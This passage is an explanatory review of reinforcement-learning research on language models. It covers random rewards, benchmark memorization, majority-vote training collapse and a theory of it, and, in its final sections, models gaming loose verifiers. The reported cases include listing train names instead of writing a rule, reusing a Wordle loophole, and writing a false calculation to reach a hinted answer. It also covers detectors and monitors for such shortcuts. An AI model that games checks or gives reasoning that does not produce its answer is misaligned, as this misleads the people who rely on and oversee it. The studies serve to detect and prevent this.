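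Chen and colleagues also argue that clipping is too rare to provide a learning signal. It affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This argument is weaker evidence than their training runs, because the unclipped part is random and mostly cancels over time, while a bias accumulates. The accumulated noise grows with the square root of the number of updates, so a steady bias one-seventeenth as large would match it after about 300 updates.

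The two groups' results may conflict less than they seem to, because unclipped runs vary a lot. Shao and colleagues also saw some of these runs improve and others get worse, depending on the random seed. Random updates can move a model toward a better habit by chance, and clipping makes some of that drift more predictable.

Chen and colleagues offer another explanation, in which stronger models benefit more from random rewards. Suppose c of the G rollouts in a group are correct. Compared with true rewards, random ones cost the correct rollouts an average of

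c(G − c) / G

in total advantage, before division by the standard deviation. With 16 rollouts, the loss is 4 when eight are correct and 1.75 when fourteen are. However, this is exactly the total advantage that the correct rollouts would have had under true rewards. Random rewards therefore cancel the whole push toward correct answers, for strong and weak models alike. The formula helps to explain why accuracy fluctuates less in strong models, but not why it rises.

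Chen and colleagues also trained a Llama model on random rewards, as evidence that the effect isn't confined to Qwen. The model had already been trained on solutions from a stronger reasoning model. Its MATH-500 accuracy rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps of unclipped training, then dropped sharply when the gradients exploded. It also improved with clipping. A Llama model can therefore gain from random rewards, but memorization could still explain the gain, because Chen and colleagues report signs that both its base model and its teacher were exposed to MATH-500 in training.

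### Signs of memorized answers

*Reasoning or Memorization?* attributes the gains from spurious rewards largely to benchmark contamination, meaning that the model saw the benchmark's problems in earlier training. According to Gupta and Joshi (2026) in *Checking the Checkers*, that paper found that a Qwen model could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. This leaves open why a model that already contained the answers would need training to produce them.

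Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, propose that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to recall. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions trained on spurious rewards. In one test, they gave the models part of a question and scored how well they completed the text and the answer. On MATH-500, training improved completions most for questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterward. Training brought no clear improvement on LiveMathBench, which they treat as free of leaked problems. Llama and OLMo completed little on any benchmark.

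Another test used perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.5, perplexity is 2, and at 0.8 it is 1.25. On MATH-500, the perplexity of the correct answers fell during training while that of the full text rose. The model was thus getting better at predicting particular answers but worse at predicting the text around them, as would be expected if it were recalling the answers. In Llama and OLMo, both perplexities rose. On LiveMathBench, perplexity stayed high.

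The perplexity test and the comparison of accuracy across models both used checkpoints trained on incorrect rewards. Yan and colleagues describe the rewards only as spurious for the partial prompts and the tests inside the network. Their best behavioural evidence for recall therefore comes from models trained on rewards that carried some information, and may not apply to random rewards.

### Layers 18 to 20

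Yan and colleagues used activation patching to find where recall happens. They copied internal activations from the trained model into the base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much accuracy this restored. Each of the model's 28 layers has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which researchers often regard as a store of facts. Patching the MLPs restored more accuracy than patching attention. The restored accuracy stayed high up to layer 20 and dropped abruptly at layer 21. Llama and OLMo did not show this pattern.

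They conclude that layers 18 to 20 trigger the model to recall an answer, and that the layers from 21 onward adapt its internal state to carry that answer. They call these two parts the Anchor-Adapter circuit. Patching alone doesn't single out layers 18 to 20, because recovery was also high in earlier layers. But a simple classifier separated the supposedly recalled problems from the others best at layer 20, which supports locating the trigger there.

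The evidence about the later layers is less direct. Yan and colleagues replaced parts of each MLP's weights with averages and found the largest effect on the output around layers 21 and 22. The size of this effect shows how much the output depends on those weights, but they interpret it as showing where training changed the model most.

They also put the base model's MLP weights back into selected layers of the trained model. The figures are accuracies on questions they classed as leaked.

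| Model | MATH-500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 98% | 88% |
| Layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
| Layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| Base model | 78% | 50% |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 removed 12 of the 20 points gained on MATH-500 and 16 of the 38 gained on Minerva. On LiveMathBench, accuracy on the corresponding questions stayed at 70% under every reset. So part of the gain depends on these layers, but they aren't enough to produce it on their own. When Yan and colleagues kept the trained weights only in layers 18 to 22, accuracy on the Minerva questions was 46%, below that of the base model.

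The choice of questions is a larger problem. Yan and colleagues classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, but better reasoning would produce the same change. The base model scored 78% on the MATH-500 questions in this test, so it could already solve most of the problems whose answers training had supposedly made accessible.

Finally, they tried to steer the model by scaling the activations of ten neurons in one MLP. These activations, or keys, control how much each neuron adds to the output. At layer 18, weakening them lowered accuracy on the contaminated benchmarks by 3.8 points, and strengthening them raised it by 4.4. Scaling them had no consistent effect on the clean benchmark. However, the selection favoured neurons whose output matched the tokens of the correct answer, and strengthening such neurons could raise accuracy whether or not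 the model had memorized anything.

A more selective version of the intervention chose neurons with a classifier and weakened them only on prompts that seemed to trigger recall. It acted on 79 of the 128 MATH-500 questions that training had turned from wrong to right, and on none of the AIME 2025 or LiveMathBench questions. The model lost 19 of the 128 correct answers. This is fairly good evidence that some of the new answers depended on the circuit, but the model still got 85% of them right.

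### Correct rewards on problems the model has seen

Memorization can also distort training when the rewards are correct. Lin, Zhang and Feng (2026), in *To Reason or to Fabricate*, simulated memorization by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 5,000 problems, mostly with answers but no reasoning, and then ran reinforcement learning on the same problems. Afterward, the correct answer had a much higher probability in the model's early layers before the model had written any reasoning, and the probability stayed high throughout the solution.

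They also used the model's probabilities to compare how hard a solution is to predict with the reasoning first and with the answer first. If the reasoning really leads to the answer, the solution should be easier to predict with the reasoning first. On the seen problems, this advantage fell from 14.84 in the original model to 6.08 after fine-tuning and 0.93 after reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, the unseen comparison, it fell from 13.72 to 6.92 and then to 4.28.

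Reinforcement learning therefore reduced the advantage by about twice as much on seen problems, although most of the total decline came from fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues infer that the model now reasons backward from a known answer on about half of the seen problems. An average near zero is consistent with that, but it can't show how many problems changed. MATH-500 is also an imperfect comparison because there are signs that Qwen2.5 models have seen it.

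HIPPO, a proposed remedy, generates extra solutions with the correct answer in the prompt, and a judge model compares them with ordinary ones. A correct ordinary solution earns an additional reward only if the judge usually prefers it. HIPPO averaged 55.5% accuracy over five benchmarks, compared with 54.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

### What clipping and memorization each explain

Clipping is the better explanation for the narrowing under random rewards. It explains why entropy fell in all three model families with clipping and rose without it. It also explains why GRPO tends to strengthen whatever a model already does often. Whether this raises accuracy depends on how often the habit leads to correct answers. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote code, and its answers were correct more than twice as often with code as with ordinary language. The Llama models had no comparable habit to strengthen.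 Incorrect and format rewards can have an effect without clipping, because they favour some rollouts over others.

Memorization may explain the large gains on older benchmarks. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024 by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose problems postdate all the models' training data, the changes under the weak and spurious rewards ranged from −0.4 to +4.5 points. Contamination would produce this pattern, though 10 points on an AIME set is only about three problems.

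Recall of stored answers can't be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues report that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which would make a memorized answer wrong. But it stopped writing code when they reworded the problems, so it may have memorized methods for familiar kinds of question as well as answers. LiveMathBench scores also rose slightly, and the gains came on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. Yan and colleagues attribute this to better formatting and existing ability.

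Gupta and Joshi regard the dispute as open. To settle it for random rewards, researchers would need to repeat the perplexity and reset tests on models trained with them, with and without clipping, over several seeds. *Spurious Rewards* recommends including spurious rewards as a control when testing a new training method, since random rewards alone can raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 20 points.

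## Training on the model's own majority vote: one answer to every question

A trainer can also compute rewards without knowing any correct answers. In majority-vote training, the policy writes several rollouts for a problem, and each rollout that agrees with the most common final answer earns a reward of 1. Correct answers are expensive to collect, and if a model usually gets a problem right, its majority answer can be used as the label instead. The experiments on spurious rewards computed the majority once, before training, but this method recomputes it from the current policy at every step, so the rewarded answer can change as the model changes.

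### Early gains, then collapse

He et al. compared majority-vote rewards with rewards for correct answers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, using eight rollouts per problem. On three sets of competition problems, majority-vote rewards at first worked as well as rewards for correct answers, and sometimes better. Then accuracy fell while the majority-vote reward kept rising.

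They tried to prevent the collapse by changing the temperature, the number of updates per batch, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts. With 64 small updates per batch instead of one, the model collapsed within 20 steps. Runs with 32 rollouts per problem collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted a full pass over the data. A KL penalty delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps. With the most stable combination of settings, the collapse came at about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

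Some of the early gain probably comes from finishing more answers rather than from reasoning better. A rollout that runs out of tokens has no final answer to match the majority answer, so the reward favours finishing. If 30% of rollouts are cut off and half of the others are correct, accuracy is 35%. Finishing every rollout at the same success rate would raise it to 50%. *What Outcome RL Buys* found this kind of gain in training on correct answers, and He and colleagues cite evidence that the early gains from self-generated rewards come from learning the output format. Such gains stop once nearly every rollout ends with a readable answer.

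Models differ widely in how long they can train on their own majority vote before collapsing. He and colleagues recorded the step at which fewer than 1% of the majority-vote rewards agreed with the true rewards. With settings chosen to speed up the collapse, seven models reached this point after 14 to 195 steps. The models that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary training on correct answers, so a short majority-vote run could help developers choose a model before an expensive run. But three of the seven lasted 22 steps or fewer and the other four at least 112, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between two groups of models.

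### Other ways to reward confidence

Majority voting measures confidence by how much the rollouts agree. He et al. also tested four rewards based on the model's own token probabilities, including the three that led to the short or repetitive text described in the first section.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common final answer | Gradual decline |
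| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities that are far from uniform, on average | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high product of the token probabilities | Very short answers |
| Trajectory-level entropy | A high average log-probability of the tokens written | Repetition |
| Token-level entropy | Low average uncertainty about the next token | Repetition |

Two of these failures follow from the arithmetic. A product of probabilities shrinks with every token, so shorter answers tend to score higher. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token answer has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token answer has one of 0.00003. Averaging the log-probabilities avoids this problem, but a model can raise the average by adding predictable text. Suppose each token in a 100-token solution has a probability of 0.8, for an average log-probability of −0.22. Adding 300 repeated tokens with a probability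 of 0.99 each raises the average to −0.06, although the solution is no better.

### Why one problem settles on its first majority answer

He and colleagues prove that majority-vote training on a single problem makes the model certain of whichever answer was most common at the start. The proof uses the formula for the penalized optimum from the first section. Let p be the probability of the majority answer. Rollouts with that answer earn 1 and all others earn 0, so the best policy for the current vote has

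p(new) = p · exp(1/β) / ( p · exp(1/β) + 1 − p )

If p is 0.4 and β is 0.5, the majority answer's probability rises to 0.83 after one round, 0.97 after two, and 0.996 after three. A real update moves the probability in the same direction, but only part of the way. In the limit, the rollouts that lead to the majority answer keep their relative probabilities, so under the theorem the model loses the other answers but keeps its different ways of reaching the majority answer.

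The theorem has two assumptions:

- The majority answer never changes during training.
- Every update makes progress. The theorem itself asks only that p rise at each step, which would allow it to level off at, say, 0.6. The proof uses a stronger condition, that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the optimum.

The first assumption is more doubtful than the second. He and colleagues tested it by training on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 rollouts per step. The majority answer stayed the same, and its share rose from 7–15% to more than 98% within 50 steps. Ordinary training uses far fewer rollouts. If a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40%, the less likely answer wins the majority in 17% of groups of eight rollouts and ties in another 23%.

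The proof also resets the reference model for the KL penalty to the latest policy in each round. With a fixed reference model, p in the example would stop at 0.83.

In another experiment, He et al. tested the same idea with the trajectory-level entropy reward, training the model separately on each of 25 problems for 100 passes. When the model always picked its most probable next token, its answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training strengthened the model's initial preference.

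However, sharpening on each problem can't account for all the results. If every problem converged on its first majority answer, the trained model could score no higher than the base model's majority vote. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.8% by majority vote over 1,024 samples. After majority-vote training on the same 30 problems, its single answers were right 68.1% of the time, so the majority must have changed on some of them. (The same model also improves on AIME 2024 under random rewards, so the vote may not deserve all the credit.)

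Training on one problem also affects the model's answers to others. He et al. picked six problems on which the rollout with the highest reward was usually wrong. Training on any one of them still corrected the model's answers to two other problems.

### One answer for all problems

The theorem treats each problem separately. If 1,000 problems start with 1,000 different majority answers, they end with the same 1,000 answers, and the model's accuracy settles at the accuracy of the first vote. In real runs, however, the model can end up giving the same answer to nearly every problem. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 7,500 mathematics problems with majority-vote rewards. By the last 50 steps, the model answered "1" to nearly everything. Its accuracy had fallen from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about the share of problems whose correct answer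 is 1.

The theorem also doesn't include the number of training problems, which strongly affects whether training collapses. He et al. trained the same model on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems. Every run had 600 steps of 32 problems, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. Training was stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. Across three random seeds, none of the runs with 32 problems collapsed, and all of those with 512 did.

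Training on small sets was safe even when the votes were wrong. In one run, He and colleagues used 32 problems for which nearly all of the initial majority answers were incorrect. After 100 steps the majority was wrong on every training problem, yet scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. They suggest that a model can overfit to a few problems without changing its general behaviour. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the starting model reached 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512. A factor of two seems small for such a sharp difference in outcome, and the explanation doesn't predict the training set size at which the outcome should change.

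Ye and colleagues attribute the common answer to the model's last layer, which has parameters that raise or lower the score of a given answer on every problem at once. If "1" gets the most votes in a batch, the update raises its score on every problem, which helps it get more votes in the next batch. Once all rollouts give the same answer, GRPO provides no learning signal, so the policy stays there.

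This explains how a common answer can spread and persist. But GRPO also has nothing to learn from once the model has settled on a separate answer for each problem, so the argument doesn't show which of these two end states a run will reach, or why the outcome should depend on the number of problems.

### How undecided problems amplify a shared push

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) answers both questions for a simplified model. Each problem has two possible answers, + and −, and the policy gives + with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z is the problem's logit. The logit is positive if the policy prefers + and negative if it prefers −. The trainer draws three answers, gives those in the majority a reward of 1, and applies a plain policy gradient. The change in z is an average over the three answers, to which each rewarded + contributes 1 − p and each rewarded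 − contributes −p.

All three answers are + with probability p³, and the average update is then 1 − p. All three are − with probability (1 − p)³, and the average update is then −p. When the vote splits two to one, the updates toward + and toward − cancel in expectation. The expected update, which Ding calls the drift, is therefore

F = p³(1 − p) − (1 − p)³p = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The drift is zero when the model has no preference. It grows to 0.096 at p = 0.79 and then shrinks toward zero as the model becomes certain. GRPO learns only from the split votes, but its expected update is F times the square root of 2, so its drift has the same shape.

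On its own, each problem just moves further toward its current majority answer, as in the theorem by He and colleagues. In a network, however, problems share parameters, as in the earlier accounts of training on correct answers. Ding represents this sharing with a single number v that shifts every problem's logit:

z = u + λv

The variable u is specific to one problem, and λ is the strength of the shared coupling. In a language model, v could be a preference for short answers or the output score of the token "1".

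Suppose half the problems lean toward + with a logit of 0.5 and half toward − with a logit of −0.5. Their effects on v cancel. If sampling noise then shifts every logit by 0.1 toward +, the problems that lean toward + have a drift of 0.067 in that direction, and the others have a drift of 0.047 toward −. The average drift is now toward +, so v moves further that way.

If the logits start at 2 and −2, the same shift has the opposite effect. The two drifts become 0.076 toward + and 0.084 toward −, so v moves back.

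The outcome depends on the slope of F, which is positive when the logit is between −1.32 and 1.32 (p between 0.21 and 0.79). Problems in this unstable range, where the model's answers are undecided, amplify any push toward a common answer, while problems outside it, where the answers are confident, damp the push.

### The race that sets the critical number of problems

The shared push can grow only while problems remain in the window, and their own sharpening constantly moves them out of it. Ding calculates which effect dominates. Let N be the number of training problems, η the learning rate, a the size of each problem's logit, and w the shared shift in the logits.

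1. Each problem gets about 1/N of the training, so its own preference grows at a rate of ηF(a)/N. This is the local sharpening.
2. All problems contribute to the shared parameter, so the shared shift grows at a rate of ηλ²F′(a)w, where F′ is the slope of F. N does not appear in this rate. The factor λ appears twice because it scales both the update to v and the effect of v on each logit.
3. Dividing the second rate by the first removes time and the learning rate. As a rises, the logarithm of w grows at a rate of λ²N · F′(a)/F(a) per unit of a.
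4. Adding this up from the starting confidence to the edge of the window gives a total growth in ln w of λ²NG, where G = ln(0.096 / F(a)) and a is now the starting confidence.
5. Sampling noise starts the shift at some small size δ. The problems that preferred the losing answer switch when δ · exp(λ²NG) reaches roughly 1.

Solving for N gives the critical number of problems:

N(critical) ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

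With more problems, the model takes longer to settle on an answer to each one, so the shared shift has more time to grow. If the model starts out more confident in its answers, G is smaller and the critical number is higher.

With a coupling of λ = 0.1 and a starting confidence of a = 0.5, p is 0.622, F is 0.0576 and G is ln(0.0962/0.0576), or 0.514. The shared shift then grows by a factor of exp(0.514), about 1.7, with 100 problems and by a factor of about 170 with 1,000. In Ding's simulations, collapse becomes likely when ln w grows by about 2.64, a factor of 14. The critical number of problems should therefore be 2.64 / (0.01 × 0.514), or 514. In simulated runs with these settings, it was about 536.

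This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ding obtained the figure of 2.64 by fitting simulations that included these runs. One constant does work fairly well across different settings, which is a better test. Raising λ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the critical number from 5,750 to 60, and varying the starting confidence moved it between 189 and 8,740. In these sweeps, the fitted constant stayed between 2.1 and 3.6. When every problem started outside the window, none switched its answer in any run, even after training ten times as long in most settings.

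Sharing can also protect a model. If learning to be more confident on one problem makes the model more confident in its different answers to other problems, they all leave the window sooner. Call the strength of this protective coupling μ. The critical number in the example then becomes

N(critical) = 1 / (λ²G/2.64 − μ²)

The number of training problems needed to cause collapse rises from 514 to about 955 with μ = 0.03, and becomes infinite near μ = 0.044. Above that value, no number of training problems should cause collapse.

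The theory fits He and colleagues' experiment on training-set size. Every run had the same number of steps, so the shared shift had equal time to grow, but with small sets, each problem got enough training to settle early. The theory also fits their finding that models with higher initial entropy collapse sooner.

The results from He and colleagues on the number of rollouts are harder to reconcile with Ding's threshold. Ding's critical number of problems rises from about 550 with three answers per vote to about 1,560 with 16, so larger votes should make training safer. But He and colleagues found that training collapsed sooner with larger groups. Both could be true if 17,000 problems is far above the threshold in either case, since larger groups could then speed up a collapse that would have happened anyway.

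### Tests on a small Transformer

Ding also trained small Transformers to decide whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. Each network trained briefly on correct answers, then only on its own majority votes. In 71% of the 924 runs, the network ended up giving the same answer to most inputs.

The main comparison removes the shared direction. One version of the network runs once on the input and once on the input with its halves swapped, then subtracts the second output from the first. Anything that shifts the output equally on all inputs cancels. This version collapsed in none of 168 runs. Ding then added back an output bias that affects every problem. When the coupling through this bias was at least as strong as an update's effect on the problem's own logit, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is strong evidence that, in this network, a direction shared by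 all problems causes the uniform answers.

An ordinary version of the network also collapsed more often when trained on more problems. In one setting, it collapsed in none of six runs with 16 problems and in all six with 512 or more. Lowering the model's initial confidence also increased the number of collapses.

The simplified model was much less successful at predicting individual outcomes. Ding measured each network's couplings and initial logits before majority-vote training, put them into the model, and compared its predictions with what happened. It correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse for 71% of 154 combinations of network, settings and training-set size, slightly less than the 73% that always predicting collapse would have got right.

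The predictions ranked the runs better than that figure suggests. In a randomly chosen pair of one collapsed run and one stable run, the collapsed run had the higher predicted risk about 87% of the time. But almost all the errors were missed collapses. The network collapsed in 43 combinations that were predicted to be stable, and stayed stable in only one that was predicted to collapse. One confident network had a G of zero to three decimal places, so the theory predicts almost no growth in the shared shift, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed.

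Measuring the couplings before training can't establish that a network is safe, because they change during training. In one network, the protective coupling, measured relative to the part of each update that affects only its own problem, fell from 0.42 to 0.07 within a single pass over the data. Nobody has yet measured these couplings in a full-size language model or used them to predict its threshold, so the theory is a plausible but unconfirmed explanation for the results of He and colleagues.

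### Balanced answers can still be wrong

To counter a drift toward one answer, the trainer could reward variety across problems. Ding adds a bonus for the entropy of all the answers in a batch taken together. The bonus opposes any drift of the batch toward one answer, and according to the theory, a weight above 0.5 is always enough to stop it. When half the answers are + and half are −, the bonus has no effect, so the model can still become more certain about each problem.

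In the simplified model, the bonus prevented collapse and preserved accuracy. In the Transformer, it prevented only collapse. Seven of eight runs collapsed without the bonus, and none of the 24 runs with a bonus weight of 0.5 or more did, but accuracy still fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. The network gave both answers equally often and with high confidence, following a rule that had little to do with the task.

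Ding attributes this to other shared directions in the network. Some of them push half the problems toward + and the other half toward −, which leaves the overall balance unchanged, so the bonus has no effect on them. Once the bonus suppresses the uniform direction, the strongest of these other directions dominates. Uniform answers are therefore only the most visible result of this instability, and a check that counts distinct answers could miss the others.

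### Keeping the vote away from the answer

Ye and colleagues' remedy is to leave the final answer out of the update. Each rollout's reward still depends on the vote, but the update applies only to the reasoning and the formatting around the answer. This removes the most direct way of making a popular answer more popular on every problem. They had found that during ordinary majority-vote training, the probabilities of answer tokens moved away from the starting model much faster than those of reasoning tokens.

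The full method also replaces the all-or-nothing vote with a reward equal to the answer's share of the votes, and improves the vote by having the model compare pairs of solutions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 35.2% over nine benchmarks with the full method, 32.6% with majority voting, and 35.6% with training on correct answers. The majority-voting score comes from its best checkpoint, before the worst of the collapse.

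Other runs show that training stays stable because the update leaves out the answer tokens. When Ye and colleagues put them back, the collapse returned. Giving these tokens a quarter of their usual weight was safe, but half led to a gradual decline and three-quarters to a rapid collapse.

Ye and colleagues also present a proof that the method prevents the model from giving every question the same answer. The proof assumes that a model can force agreement through its reasoning only by changing much of the text, which would incur a large KL penalty. This assumption may not hold, because a model could write "so the answer is 1" just before the final answer, and the update would reinforce those words. Over ten passes through the data, they found no sign that the collapse had moved into the reasoning.

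Larger models may need the remedy less. With Qwen3-14B-Base, majority voting reached 79.8% on the validation problems and then fell only to 75.1%, while the masked version ended at 80.3%. This would fit Ding's theory if the larger model starts with fewer undecided problems. But He and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B collapsed sooner than Qwen3-1.7B, so larger models are not always more stable.

### Checking the popular answer

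Another approach uses the vote to choose a candidate answer and a more reliable check to determine whether it earns a reward. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) translate the problem and its most common answer into a formal statement and try to prove it with Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. If the proof succeeds, the rollouts with that answer earn 1 and the others earn 0. Only one answer per problem needs checking, which limits the computation required.

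If no proof is found, the method lowers the reward of the majority answer and gives higher rewards to the more common of the remaining answers. Suppose five of eight rollouts answer 12, two answer 7 and one answers 9. With a penalty strength of 1, the rewards are −0.23 for each 12, +0.49 for each 7 and +0.18 for the 9. The eight rewards add up to zero, apart from rounding, and differ enough for GRPO to keep learning.

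Chen and colleagues report first-try accuracy comparable to that of training on correct answers, and higher pass@k. A popular wrong answer can no longer reinforce itself as long as the formal statement matches the original problem. The method's weakness is its fallback when a proof attempt fails. An attempt can fail because the answer is wrong, but also because the translation failed or the proof search ran out of time. In the last two cases, the method penalizes the majority answer even if it is correct, and may reward a wrong one.

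He and colleagues tried a check that needs less computation on Countdown puzzles, in which the model judges whether its own arithmetic expression is valid and reaches the target. An instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B improved from just above 60% accuracy to more than 80%. Agreement between the model's judgments and the true results dropped at about step 200 as the policy began to exploit the check, but later recovered. The base model learned with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt, so this approach depends on how well the model follows instructions before training starts.

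## Flawed answer checkers: passing the check without doing the task

Majority-vote training fails because it has no correct answers to check against. A verifier with the correct answers can still reward wrong outputs if its check is less strict than the task requires. Training can then concentrate the policy on outputs that pass the check without doing the task.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple case of this in logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a short logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car". The verifier accepts a rule if it picks out all the eastbound trains and none of the westbound ones. Some models listed the trains instead, which passes the check without giving any rule.

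### Renaming the trains

Two trains are enough to show the difference between a rule and a list:

| | Original puzzle | Renamed puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Eastbound train | train0, with a red car | t1, with a red car |
| Westbound train | train1, with a blue car | t2, with a blue car |
| Rule: a train with a red car is eastbound | Correct | Correct |
| List: train0 is eastbound, train1 is westbound | Correct | Wrong, because t1 isn't on the list |

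A real rule still works when the names in a problem are changed, so Helff and colleagues check each output twice, once with the original names and once with new ones. They count an output as a shortcut if it passes only the first check. The test uses only the model's output, so it also works on closed models.

However, it catches only lists that use names. A model could also list the eastbound trains by describing each one's particular combination of cars. Such a list would still pass after the renaming, because colours and other attributes stay the same.

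### Which models wrote lists

Each model answered 1,000 puzzles in 20 levels of difficulty. Effort is the amount of reasoning that the model does before it answers.

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 puzzles | Hardest 250 puzzles solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 84 | 44% |
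| GPT-5-nano | 368 | 3% |
| Olmo-3 7B | 0 | 0% |
| Olmo-3 32B | 0 | 2% |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% |
| Eight models classed as trained without RLVR | 0 | 0–14% |

(The paper's text gives 84 shortcuts for GPT-5-mini at high effort, but its table adds up to 83.)

With more effort, GPT-5-mini solved more puzzles but also took more shortcuts. Of the hardest puzzles it failed to solve, it took a shortcut on none at low effort, about 9% at medium effort and 42% at high effort. Across all models, shortcuts were also more common on harder puzzles, with 40 in levels 1 to 10 and 458 in levels 11 to 20. GPT-5-nano produced nearly three-quarters of these, but GPT-5-mini also took more shortcuts as the puzzles got harder.

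These counts are weak evidence for Helff and colleagues' conclusion that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR. The models differ in size, training data and developer, and the training methods of OpenAI's closed models are presumed rather than known. Two of the three Olmo models went through RLVR and produced no shortcuts. The closest comparison is between Olmo-3 32B, which produced none, and Olmo-3.1, which had the same setup but a longer RLVR stage and produced 13.

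In one puzzle, GPT-5 presented its list as a rule that a train is eastbound if it has any of several cars, which it identified by name. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may push models to conceal their shortcuts. Alternatively, the model may have written its list as a rule because the prompt demands one.

### Changing only the verifier

A controlled experiment gives much better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, a model that had not yet been through RLVR, for about 500 steps each. They rewarded one copy for passing the original check and the other for passing the check with new names, and kept everything else the same.

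In the first run, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. After that, the score on the original check kept rising while the score on the renamed check levelled off. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. In the second run, the gap stayed near zero.

So training with a loose verifier can produce this shortcut, and tightening the verifier can remove the incentive for it. This may also be why the two Olmo-3 models wrote no lists. If no verifier in their training accepted lists, RLVR never rewarded them. But the experiment used only one run per verifier, a fairly small model and a single kind of puzzle. It is still unknown whether the result carries over to mathematics or other kinds of reasoning.

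*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had newer models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and a loophole involving the hidden word. GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed several games to find the loophole, and once they had used it, they almost always used it again. Qwen 3.6 and Kimi K2.5 never did. The models' parameters didn't change between games, so the repetition came from memory, not from policy collapse through training. Still, one successful exploit can be enough for a model to keep repeating it for the rest of a session.

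### Planted hints and biased rewards

Researchers can also plant a loophole so that they know which outputs depend on it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, using GRPO training on about 20,000 mathematics problems. In one version, the correct answer appeared in the prompt, disguised as the problem's index number. In another, the prompts were normal but the verifier accepted any answer that was correct or divisible by 5. They made similar changes to a set of code-reading problems, where the biased verifier accepted any answer containing a 2.

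Zhang and colleagues first trained a model without loopholes, then trained each version with a loophole until its reward was higher than the first model's. The model trained with hints failed when they removed the hint from the prompts or replaced it with a misleading one. They conclude that this model had lost its ability to reason.

Their own examples suggest something a little different. One problem asks how many of 93 students take only mathematics, given that each takes mathematics, a foreign language or both, with 70 in mathematics and 54 in a language. The answer is 39, because 70 + 54 − 93 = 31 students take both. Without a hint, the trained model correctly worked out 39 and repeated it several times. It then wrote that 28 would better fit the options typically given in such problems, and answered 28.

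The model trained with the biased verifier did much the same. It had to find the constant term of (1 + x²)(1 − 1/x)⁶, which is the sum of 1 and 15. It found both numbers but answered 15, which is divisible by 5, instead of 16. In both cases the model could still do the mathematics, but its final answer no longer depended on it. Two examples aren't enough to tell how common this was.

Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, had already found similar behaviour with slightly different loopholes. When their verifier accepted any negative number, models reasoned as usual and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. When the prompt contained the answer, a model could write a false calculation to reach it. For a problem about arranging books whose correct answer was 48, the model wrote that 2! × 2! × 3! × 4 = 48, although the product is 96.

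### Answers that come too early

A model that takes its answer from the prompt can give that answer before it finishes reasoning. Wang and colleagues use this to detect shortcuts. They cut off the reasoning at several points, make the model answer immediately, and record the average reward at each point. Their score is the area under the resulting curve.

Suppose researchers cut the reasoning off at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length. A model that works out the answer might earn average rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0, for an area under the reward curve of 0.34. A model that copies a hint might earn 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, for an area of 0.93.

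Zhang and colleagues measure the model's certainty instead of its reward. After each reasoning step, they make the model start its answer and compute the entropy of the next token. Low entropy early on means the model has already settled on an answer. Their method needs neither a verifier nor repeated sampling, so it ran more than ten times as fast as Wang and colleagues' method.

They compared both methods against a monitor, a language model that reads the reasoning and looks for signs of a shortcut. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. F1 combines the share of flagged outputs that are shortcuts with the share of shortcuts that the method flags, and a perfect score is 1.

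| Loophole | Monitor | Early reward | Early certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, hint | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mathematics, biased verifier | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Code, hint | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
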